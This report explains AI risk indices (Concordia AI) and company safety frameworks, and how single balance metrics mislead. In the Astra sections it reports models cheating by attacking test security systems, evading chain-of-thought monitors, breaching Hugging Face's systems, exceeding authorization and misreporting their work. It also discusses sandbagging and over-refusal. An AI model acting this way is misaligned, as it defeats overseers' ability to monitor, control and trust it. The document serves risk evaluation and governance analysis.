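A developer can also make a model safer without training it further. In another experiment, Shanghai AI Laboratory had the model propose four continuations at each step of an answer. Separate models scored them for safety, values and knowledge, and the system kept the best one. On the lab's internal tests, the safety score rose from 77.1 to 93.8, and accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 49.2% to 54.3%. The method requires extra computation for every answer, which neither axis of the capability-safety plane measures.

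## Concordia AI's Risk Index, which sets dangerous capability against safeguards

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform measures dangerous capability rather than general capability, so a higher Capability Score means more risk unless safeguards improve enough to offset it. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It combines each model's Capability Score and Safety Score into a Risk Index for each of four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system).

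Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In the 2025 first edition, the largest rise was 50%. The two rises may not be comparable, because a change in benchmarks or weights between versions could give the same model a different index.

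In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The May and August reports can both be right because a risk index can rise while safeguards improve.

### From two scores to one index

Concordia draws on public benchmarks. These are some of the ones in the 2025 edition, with their results:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Side | Result |
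|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer questions about cyberattacks | Capability | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploit flaws in software | Capability | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Solve hacking challenges | Capability | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshoot laboratory protocols | Capability | Four models beat human experts |
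| LAB-Bench CloningScenarios | Solve problems about cloning experiments | Capability | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Interpret DNA and protein sequences | Capability | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| WMDP-Chem | Answer questions relevant to chemical weapons | Capability | Scores rose slightly |
| SciKnowEval | Refuse harmful biology questions | Safety | 40% of models refused over 80% of them |
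| SOSBench-Bio | Refuse harmful biology questions | Safety | 15% of models refused over 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refuse harmful chemistry questions | Safety | 30% of models refused over 80% of them |
| StrongReject | Resist 31 jailbreak methods | Safety | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Stay honest | Safety | Four models scored above 80 |

Concordia counts WMDP as a test of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues reversed its scoring and counted it as a test of safety. Concordia's choice is clearer, since a model can have detailed knowledge of pathogens and still refuse to share it. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025), a benchmark of safeguards, likewise describes WMDP as a measure of dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, rather than of how well safeguards withstand misuse.

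The Risk Index is meant to be high for models that combine high dangerous capability with low safety. A simple formula that behaves this way (an illustration, not Concordia's own) multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety:

illustrative index = *C* × (100 − *S*) / 100

Here *C* is the Capability Score and *S* is the Safety Score, both from 0 to 100. Suppose a model called Kite scores 30 for capability and 50 for safety. Its index is 30 × 0.5, or 15. Its successor, Kite 2, scores 90 for capability and 60 for safety, so its index is 90 × 0.4, or 36. The index more than doubled even though the Safety Score rose by ten points.

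An index like this can also conflict with the AI-45° Law, because equal gains in capability and safety can raise or lower the index. A model that goes from 30 for capability and 40 for safety to 40 and 50 follows a 45° path, yet its index rises from 18 to 20. A more capable model that goes from 60 and 50 to 70 and 60 also follows a 45° path, but its index falls from 30 to 28.

### The Risk Pareto Frontier

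An ordinary Pareto frontier contains the best models, those that no other model beats on both axes. Concordia's Risk Pareto Frontier is the reverse. A model is on it if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Here are four more invented models, with the illustrative index:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Index | On the risk frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | 60 | 30 | 42 | Yes |
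| Harrier | 80 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Wren | 50 | 60 | 20 | No |
| Plover | 85 | 90 | 8.5 | Yes |

Wren is off the frontier because Osprey and Harrier are both more capable and less safe, so no formula is needed to see that they are worse in this domain. Osprey has weaker safeguards than Harrier but is also less capable, so deciding which is more dangerous requires a judgement about how much each score matters.

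The frontier is useful because it depends only on how the models rank on each axis, so rescaling either score leaves the same models on it. If the Risk Index always rises with capability and falls with safety, the model with the highest index is also on the frontier, because any model that was both more capable and less safe would have a higher index.

The frontier marks the worst combinations of the two scores, but not every model on it is especially risky. Plover is there only because no other model is more capable. Its safety score of 90 gives it a much lower index than Wren, which is off the frontier. The least safe model is also always on the frontier, however weak it is. The developer of the most capable model in a domain can't get it off the frontier by improving its safeguards. It comes off only if someone else releases a more capable and less safe model. The frontier is therefore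 useful for choosing which models to examine, but not for assigning blame.

### What the 2025 edition found

Over the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index rose in all four domains:

| Domain | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures track the highest index any model has reached so far, so they can never fall. Suppose the riskiest new model scores 30 in one quarter, 39 in the next, and 25 in the third. The record has risen by 30%, even though the riskiest new model now scores lower than the one in the first quarter. Concordia's figures therefore show that somebody released a riskier model than any before it, but they don't show whether the typical model became riskier. The record still matters because an attacker can choose the model that is easiest to misuse,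 and older models may still be available.

The percentages also don't show which domain is most dangerous. A 50% rise from 20 adds 10 points, while a 31% rise from 50 adds more than 15.

Concordia found large differences between model families. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four domains. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan.

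The declines are encouraging because new models in a family are usually more capable than the old ones, so a falling index probably means that safeguards improved faster than capability. Claude's low scores also fit the safety ranking by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in which Claude Opus 4.5 came first.

Concordia's most important finding was that reasoning models had much higher Capability Scores than other models but roughly the same Safety Scores. Under the illustrative formula, if capability rises from 50 to 75 while safety stays at 60, the index rises from 20 to 30.

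Concordia also points out that most models on the Risk Pareto Frontier were reasoning models. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of Safety Scores, because highly capable models tend to end up on the frontier whatever their safety. The Safety Score result is milder than the one Huang and colleagues found for s1.1-32B, whose rate of harmful answers more than tripled after reasoning training. A likely reason is that Huang and colleagues measured that model before giving it further safety training, while Concordia tested models as developers had released them.

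The capability results have some independent support. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in the institute's tests now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. In 2025, models also began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they could complete only those requiring less than a year.

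### Refusals as a stand-in for safeguards

For misuse, the safety benchmarks mostly measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks. On SciKnowEval, 35% of models refused fewer than half of the harmful biology prompts, while on SOSBench-Bio 35% refused fewer than a fifth. A Safety Score for biology therefore depends heavily on which of these tests it includes and how it weights them.

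A high refusal rate may also give less protection than it seems to. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and an attacker tries five phrasings of the same request, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the attacker has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests fail whatever the phrasing, but a persistent attacker will usually succeed more often than the average benchmark prompt.

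Averages over jailbreak methods have a similar weakness. A model that always resists 30 of the 31 methods in StrongReject but never resists the other would average about 97%, even though an attacker who knew about that method would always succeed.

Refusals can also distort the capability score. If a model refuses a question on a test of dangerous knowledge, the tester may mark the answer wrong. The same refusal then lowers the model's Risk Index twice, by making the model look both less capable and safer.

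None of the safety benchmarks in the table above checks for over-refusal. A model that refused everything would have an index of zero under the illustrative formula. This makes sense if the index is only meant to measure how much harm a model could do, but a company that followed the index alone could lower its score by making its product useless.

Scale AI deals with this problem by pairing every adversarial prompt in Fortress with a harmless one. Fortress uses more than 1,010 expert-written prompts covering weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and criminal and financial activities. Each model gets one score for potentially harmful content and another for over-refusal, and an ideal model scores low on both. The Risk Index leaves out over-refusal, which would matter to a virologist with a legitimate question.

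The Risk Index may also overstate the risk from a company with strong safeguards outside the model, because refusal tests can miss them. Still, another organization has also found weak protection against misuse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major Chinese think tank with ties to the state tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

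### Honesty as a stand-in for loss-of-control risk

A model's refusal of harmful requests is weak evidence of whether it would escape human control, so Concordia uses honesty as a proxy in that domain. It calls honesty an "early warning indicator" because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about its actions and intentions. In the first edition, 30% of models scored below 50 on MASK, the honesty benchmark.

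Honesty is a reasonable proxy for controllability, because supervisors rely on what a system tells them when they can't check everything it does. But a model can have one without the other. A model that announced it was switching off its monitoring software would be honest but out of control. Another model might lie when a prompt pressures it to please a customer, yet never resist an instruction to stop.

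Relying on one benchmark creates another problem when developers have a stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that one developer's risk framework already uses MASK to set its threshold for loss of control, requiring a dishonesty rate below 50%. The incentive to train for a public test grows as companies and outside monitors depend on it more.

The Risk Index also doesn't include the likelihood of a loss of control. The Chinese think tank that tested coding models acknowledged the risk but, according to Concordia AI, ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking is compatible with the 50% rise in Concordia's index, because models can have more of the abilities and habits that would make a loss of control possible while its probability remains low or unknown.

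### When public benchmarks run out of room

The best score on CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit was already 91.7 in 2025, so a perfect score would be only 9% higher. The remaining room on WMDP-Cyber was about 14%. As the strongest models approach perfect scores, the Risk Index will understate further growth in their cyberattack skills.

Capability gains on nearly saturated tests could not have produced the severalfold rise in 2026. The rise could come from domains or models that started with low scores, from weaker safeguards, or from changes in how version 2.0 measures risk. If models became several times as risky, safeguards need urgent attention, but if the scale changed, some of the risk already existed and the older tests missed it.

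Memorisation can also distort the index. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test may look more dangerous than it is, while one that has memorised which prompts to refuse may look safer than it is. The second error is worse for a system meant to give warning.

### Safeguards that a user can remove

The Safety Score is hardest to interpret for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the 2025 edition, the most capable models were mostly proprietary. Overall, though, open-weight and proprietary models had similar levels of capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower.

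Newer evidence is less favourable to open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers an evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The article puts the model only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on capability but describes open-weight models as far behind on safety. Both this result and Concordia's could be right, since this evaluation concerns one leading model and Concordia compared many.

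An open model can pose more risk than a closed model with the same scores. Suppose each scores 70 for dangerous capability and 80 for safety, giving both an illustrative index of 14. A skilled user can fine-tune the open model until it stops refusing harmful requests. In the worst case, its safety score falls to zero and its index rises to 70, five times the original figure. Its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users of the closed model can't alter its weights, and its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts.

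For misuse, an open-weight model should therefore have two Safety Scores, one for the model as released and one after testers have tried to remove its safeguards. The second score would depend on the testers' skill and budget, but it would better reflect what a determined attacker faces. If the testers remove every safeguard, the Risk Index for misuse measures only dangerous capability.

The same adjustment makes less sense for loss of control, because most people who download a model have no reason to make it deceive them, whereas a criminal has a clear reason to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning could still damage a model's honesty by accident, so testers should measure that effect separately instead of assuming the score falls to zero.

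The *International AI Safety Report* warns that closed models could also become accessible through theft or leakage, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. A closed model's low index therefore depends on how well the company secures its weights, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

A high index after safeguards are removed also doesn't determine whether a developer should release a model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that open models give startups, teachers and governments access to tools they might not otherwise have, and let independent researchers study and stress-test AI systems directly. The Risk Index doesn't measure these benefits. A single score per model also doesn't capture staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, as in the release of GLM-5.3 that Concordia AI covered in September 2026.

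### The case for tracking models over time

Concordia argues that the platform is needed because existing evaluations are hard to compare. Developers publish assessments of their own models, but these follow no common standard and nobody independently verifies them. Outside researchers also run tests, but mostly as one-off studies that don't track changes over time. As an example of the problem, Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models similar in capability to one whose developer had assessed its risks, but didn't present comparable evaluations.

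A common set of tests helps compare models even if the tests are imperfect. If a benchmark makes every model look ten points safer than it is, the difference between two models is still correct. Concordia could therefore show that Hunyuan's biological risk was rising while DeepSeek's was falling, without knowing exactly how dangerous either was. This works only if the error is similar for each model, which is doubtful when one model is open and another is closed, or when one developer has trained its model for the test.

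Tracking over time also requires the tests to stay the same, but Concordia has to replace them as they saturate. The best solution is to run some of the older models on the new benchmarks and publish both sets of scores. Epoch AI's capability index relies on such overlaps to place models on one scale. For version 2.0, the same comparison would show how much of the severalfold rise came from the models rather than from changes to the measure.

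## Safety frameworks that tie required safeguards to capability

A company safety framework is supposed to force a decision, whereas a rise in a model's Risk Index doesn't require anyone to act. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, training it further.

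METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of tying required safeguards to capability in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development.

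### From a named threat to a decision

OpenAI's policy is a good example of how the rule works, because the company applied it to a very capable model in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins by choosing threats. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be measurable, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify, each with two thresholds:

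| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
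| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good engineering assistant would | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace |

OpenAI then tests the model against these descriptions. Testers have to bring out everything the model can do, because OpenAI doesn't have to add the safeguards if the result is low. If a model seems to be sandbagging (doing worse on a test than it could), testers can use a cautious upper estimate of its ability instead of the test result.

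Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches a capability threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. For most High capabilities, the safeguards must be ready before release. Critical capabilities also require safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

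### No credit for averages or equal rates

In simplified form, the rule is:

for every hazard *i*: if *C*ᵢ ≥ *T*ᵢ, then *S*ᵢ ≥ *R*ᵢ

Here *C*ᵢ is the model's capability in that area, *T*ᵢ is the threshold, *S*ᵢ is the strength of the safeguards and *R*ᵢ is the strength required. The developer can go ahead only if the condition holds for every hazard. Suppose a model called Tern faces a threshold of 60 and a required safeguard score of 90 in each area:

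| Hazard | Capability | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | Fails |
| Biological weapons | 65 | 99 | Passes |
| Self-improvement | 40 | 50 | Passes, because it is below the threshold |

Tern's safeguards average 92 across the two areas where it has crossed the threshold, above the required 90. Tern still fails, because excellent protection against biological misuse does not prevent cyberattacks.

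Equal progress in capability and safeguards doesn't guarantee that a model passes either. If Tern's cyber capability had risen from 50 to 70 while its cyber safeguards rose from 65 to 85, it would have moved along a 45° path from a position that required no safeguards to one where it fails. A model whose cyber capability rose from 20 to 50 with no change in safeguards would pass, although its path is flat.

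On a capability-safety plane with dangerous capability on the horizontal axis, the required safeguards form a staircase that stays level until capability reaches a threshold and then jumps. The advantage over a diagonal line is that nobody has to decide how many points of safety are worth a point of capability. The developer compares capability only with the capability threshold, and safeguards only with the required safeguards.

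The disadvantage is that the requirement changes abruptly at the threshold. Tern would face no safeguard requirement with a cyber score of 59 and a requirement of 90 with a score of 60, though it would be almost equally dangerous in both cases. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who assessed all twelve frameworks in December 2025, recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

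Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the independent proposals. Like the AI-45° Law, the framework has yellow and red lines. On the law's chart, whether a model crosses a line depends on both its capability and its safety, so a developer can bring it back across by making it safer. OpenAI's thresholds depend only on capability, so a model that reaches the Critical level stays there however good its safeguards are. The safeguards determine only what OpenAI may do with the model.

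The lines and thresholds also differ in what crossing them requires. The law's yellow line calls only for closer testing and assurance, while OpenAI's High threshold already requires working safeguards. OpenAI can release a model that reaches its Critical threshold if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Meta's policy, which METR quotes, is closer to a red line because Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk.

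### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

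The threshold refers to "many" such systems, but *Path to Astra* describes only a few. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the results would generalise, and it chose the answer that required more safeguards. That seems the right choice, because if the other answer had been wrong, OpenAI would have released a dangerous model under weaker rules.

OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. The pause followed a July cyber test in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and kept some larger training runs on hold. It restarted the main run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

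The safeguards address both criminal use of Astra and the risk of Astra acting without permission. To counter criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Its refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model and stricter rules for risky accounts add protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a harder test that addresses one weakness of average refusal rates. An automated attacker makes several attempts, adapting to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

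To see whether Astra would act without permission, OpenAI gave it very difficult hacking tasks and left open a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, but Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures in testing doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

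OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and gave ordinary users a more guarded version. It planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%.

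Because of the threshold, Astra's capability triggered delays, new controls and restricted access. A rising score on a chart would not have required any of these. But *Path to Astra* does not state a minimum refusal rate for release. It shows that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a framework of this kind is supposed to establish whether Astra is safe enough for what it can do.

### How capability can weaken a safeguard

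In 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That made it easy to justify releasing them under its framework. Given the Critical rating, OpenAI can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks.

Companies increasingly use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

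With Astra, OpenAI has to rely on controls and on the model's own behaviour. One important control is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring became harder. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

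In the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement. The 2025 framework lists only strong security controls as a requirement at that threshold, although OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far.

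These results complicate the simple rule, which treats a safeguard's strength as independent of the model's capability. A monitor that catches 95% of one model's sabotage attempts may catch a much smaller share of attempts by that model's successor, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Developers therefore have to retest safeguards on each new model, even if it hasn't crossed a new threshold.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

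OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of the model's behaviour rather than a new dangerous ability, and it did not announce that the model had crossed any new threshold. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

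A rule based only on new capabilities would have missed this. OpenAI has since described a process better suited to catching it. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is least sure of the model's behaviour then. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

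OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported on its work, yet its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than two months later, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, and the two faults may not be the same. But without a published limit for this behaviour, outsiders can't tell whether the new model met the standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

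Holding back a release also doesn't remove the risk inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that are more capable than any released system and harder to control in internal tests. Employees told Axios that some of these models may never reach the public, and Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate its risks. Frameworks that require safeguards only before release are therefore too narrow for the most capable models.

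### An assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a risk management proposal that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

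Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
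| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is more informative than the low scores because a competitor has already adopted each practice it counts, so a company can't easily dismiss it. A company could more easily dismiss a score of 18% as the result of an unfair comparison with nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its methods. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy other industries. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audits.

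Copying competitors wouldn't solve the problem, because a company that adopted the best practices in the industry would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting thresholds. Such a company would score higher in every other category.

The assessment has limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. It also records whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The criteria are based on a proposal from a group led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the assessment, so a company that preferred another approach to risk would lose points. Because the overall score is an average, a company could raise its score by adding an audit committee without making its thresholds any clearer.

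### Vague thresholds and unmeasured safeguards

A threshold is useful only if people can agree whether a model has crossed it. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them.

The frameworks use different level names for roughly the same danger. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person making a known threat. Anthropic, in the version of its policy that METR compares, uses the name CBRN-3 for the threshold at which a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background. A reader who compared only the labels would think that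 OpenAI considered the danger less serious than Microsoft did.

Numerical thresholds would be clearer, and xAI and Magic rely on them much more than most other developers do. But a fixed benchmark score can saturate or leak into training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is still developing. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the description of the danger and publish, before testing, which results would count as crossing the threshold.

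Safeguards are even harder to measure because they have no common scale. An isolated training environment, a refusal rate and a vetted list of users all reduce risk, but nobody knows how large an increase in the refusal rate would reduce risk as much as a vetted list does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but objects that it generally doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The Astra decision had the same gap. Ziosi and colleagues see a wider lack of stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks, so a company can't just adopt an accepted scale from the field.

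Legislators have started to rely on safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. This could reward vagueness, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate. The European Union's code of practice is meant to avoid this problem by asking for measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model hasn't yet reached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation.

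### Promises to pause when rivals do not

A threshold constrains a company only if the company will stop when its safeguards fall short, and stopping puts it at a disadvantage if competitors continue. Under its framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered the new version of the framework.

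A reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's strict refusals may inconvenience honest users without preventing much harm. But if every company reasons this way, small changes can add up to a large increase in accepted risk. If each revision, by any company, accepted 10% more risk than the one before, the accepted risk would more than double after eight revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively.

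Pause commitments can change too. METR counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development based on version 2.2 of its policy, but Anthropic changed its pause commitment in February 2026. It later put off pre-training new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch. A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a promised one, but outsiders can't predict it, and rivals can't count on it when they decide whether to slow down themselves.

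In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose common safety standards for AI companies. According to InfoCom, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, it would have to prove that people can still monitor the model, which fits the decline that OpenAI found in Astra. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

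The suggested measure of capability is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Its advantage is that it doesn't saturate as exam scores do, but using it would move the thresholds from dangerous capability back towards general capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking without bringing it any closer to the shared threshold.

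## What a single balance number hides

A safety framework's rule checks capability and safeguards separately. A balance metric combines the two scores into one number, which makes it easy to rank models or follow a trend. But several reasonable formulas exist, and they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Four formulas and four models

Here are four new invented models, with capability (*C*) and safety (*S*) both on a scale from 0 to 100:

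| | P | Q | R | S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Safety | 60 | 40 | 55 | 30 |
| Ratio, *S*/*C* | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Difference, *S* − *C* | −30 | −20 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*) | 72 | 48 | 52 | 30 |
| Risk product, *C*(100 − *S*)/100 | 36 | 36 | 22.5 | 21 |

R ranks first on the ratio and the difference, and P ranks first on the harmonic mean. Higher is better for all three. S1 ranks first on the risk product, where lower is better. The risk product is an illustration, not Concordia's own formula.

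P is more capable and safer than the other three models in the table, yet it ranks last on the difference and ties for last on the ratio. Anyone who wants models to be both capable and safe should prefer P, so both metrics rank it wrongly for that purpose.

Each formula depends on a value judgement. With the ratio, only the proportion between the scores matters, so P and Q tie at two points of safety for every three of capability. A developer can also raise the ratio by making a model less capable. If P lost 30 points of capability and its safety score stayed the same, its ratio would rise from 0.67 to 1.

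With the difference, each extra point of capability requires one extra point of safety. This assumes that points on the two scales are comparable, an assumption the AI-45° Law also relies on. The ranking also depends on whether the goal is a high difference or a balanced one. If the goal is balance, the best possible result is zero, and S1 ranks first with exactly that, even though it has the lowest safety score of the four.

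The harmonic mean counts capability as good in itself and gives more weight to whichever score is lower. Ten more points of safety would raise P's result from 72 to about 79, while ten more of capability would raise it only to 75. R's capability is its lower score, so the developer would raise R's result slightly more by making the model more capable than by making it safer.

In the risk product, capability is a danger that safety can cancel, so a model with a safety score of 100 gets a risk of zero however capable it is. S1 does well because it can't do much harm, even though it has the weakest safeguards. P and Q tie because P's extra 20 points of safety exactly offset its extra 30 points of capability. The product only makes sense if *C* means dangerous capability, whereas the harmonic mean only makes sense if *C* means general capability. A real model would have a different score for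 each.

The judgements are easier to compare if we ask how much P's safety would have to change to keep its result the same if its capability rose from 90 to 100.

| Formula | Change in safety |
|---|---|
| Difference | +10 |
| Ratio | +6.7 |
| Risk product | +4 |
| Harmonic mean | −3.75 |

Under the harmonic mean, P could become less safe and keep the same result.

Statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades in indices that rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, so equal weights are a judgement too. In an average, the weights set how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another, though people usually think of them as measures of importance.

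### A severe weakness behind a good average

Exchange rates also apply within an axis, because a safety score is often an average over several domains. A model that scores 95, 95, 95 and 15 in four domains has the same average, 75, as a model that scores 75 in all four.

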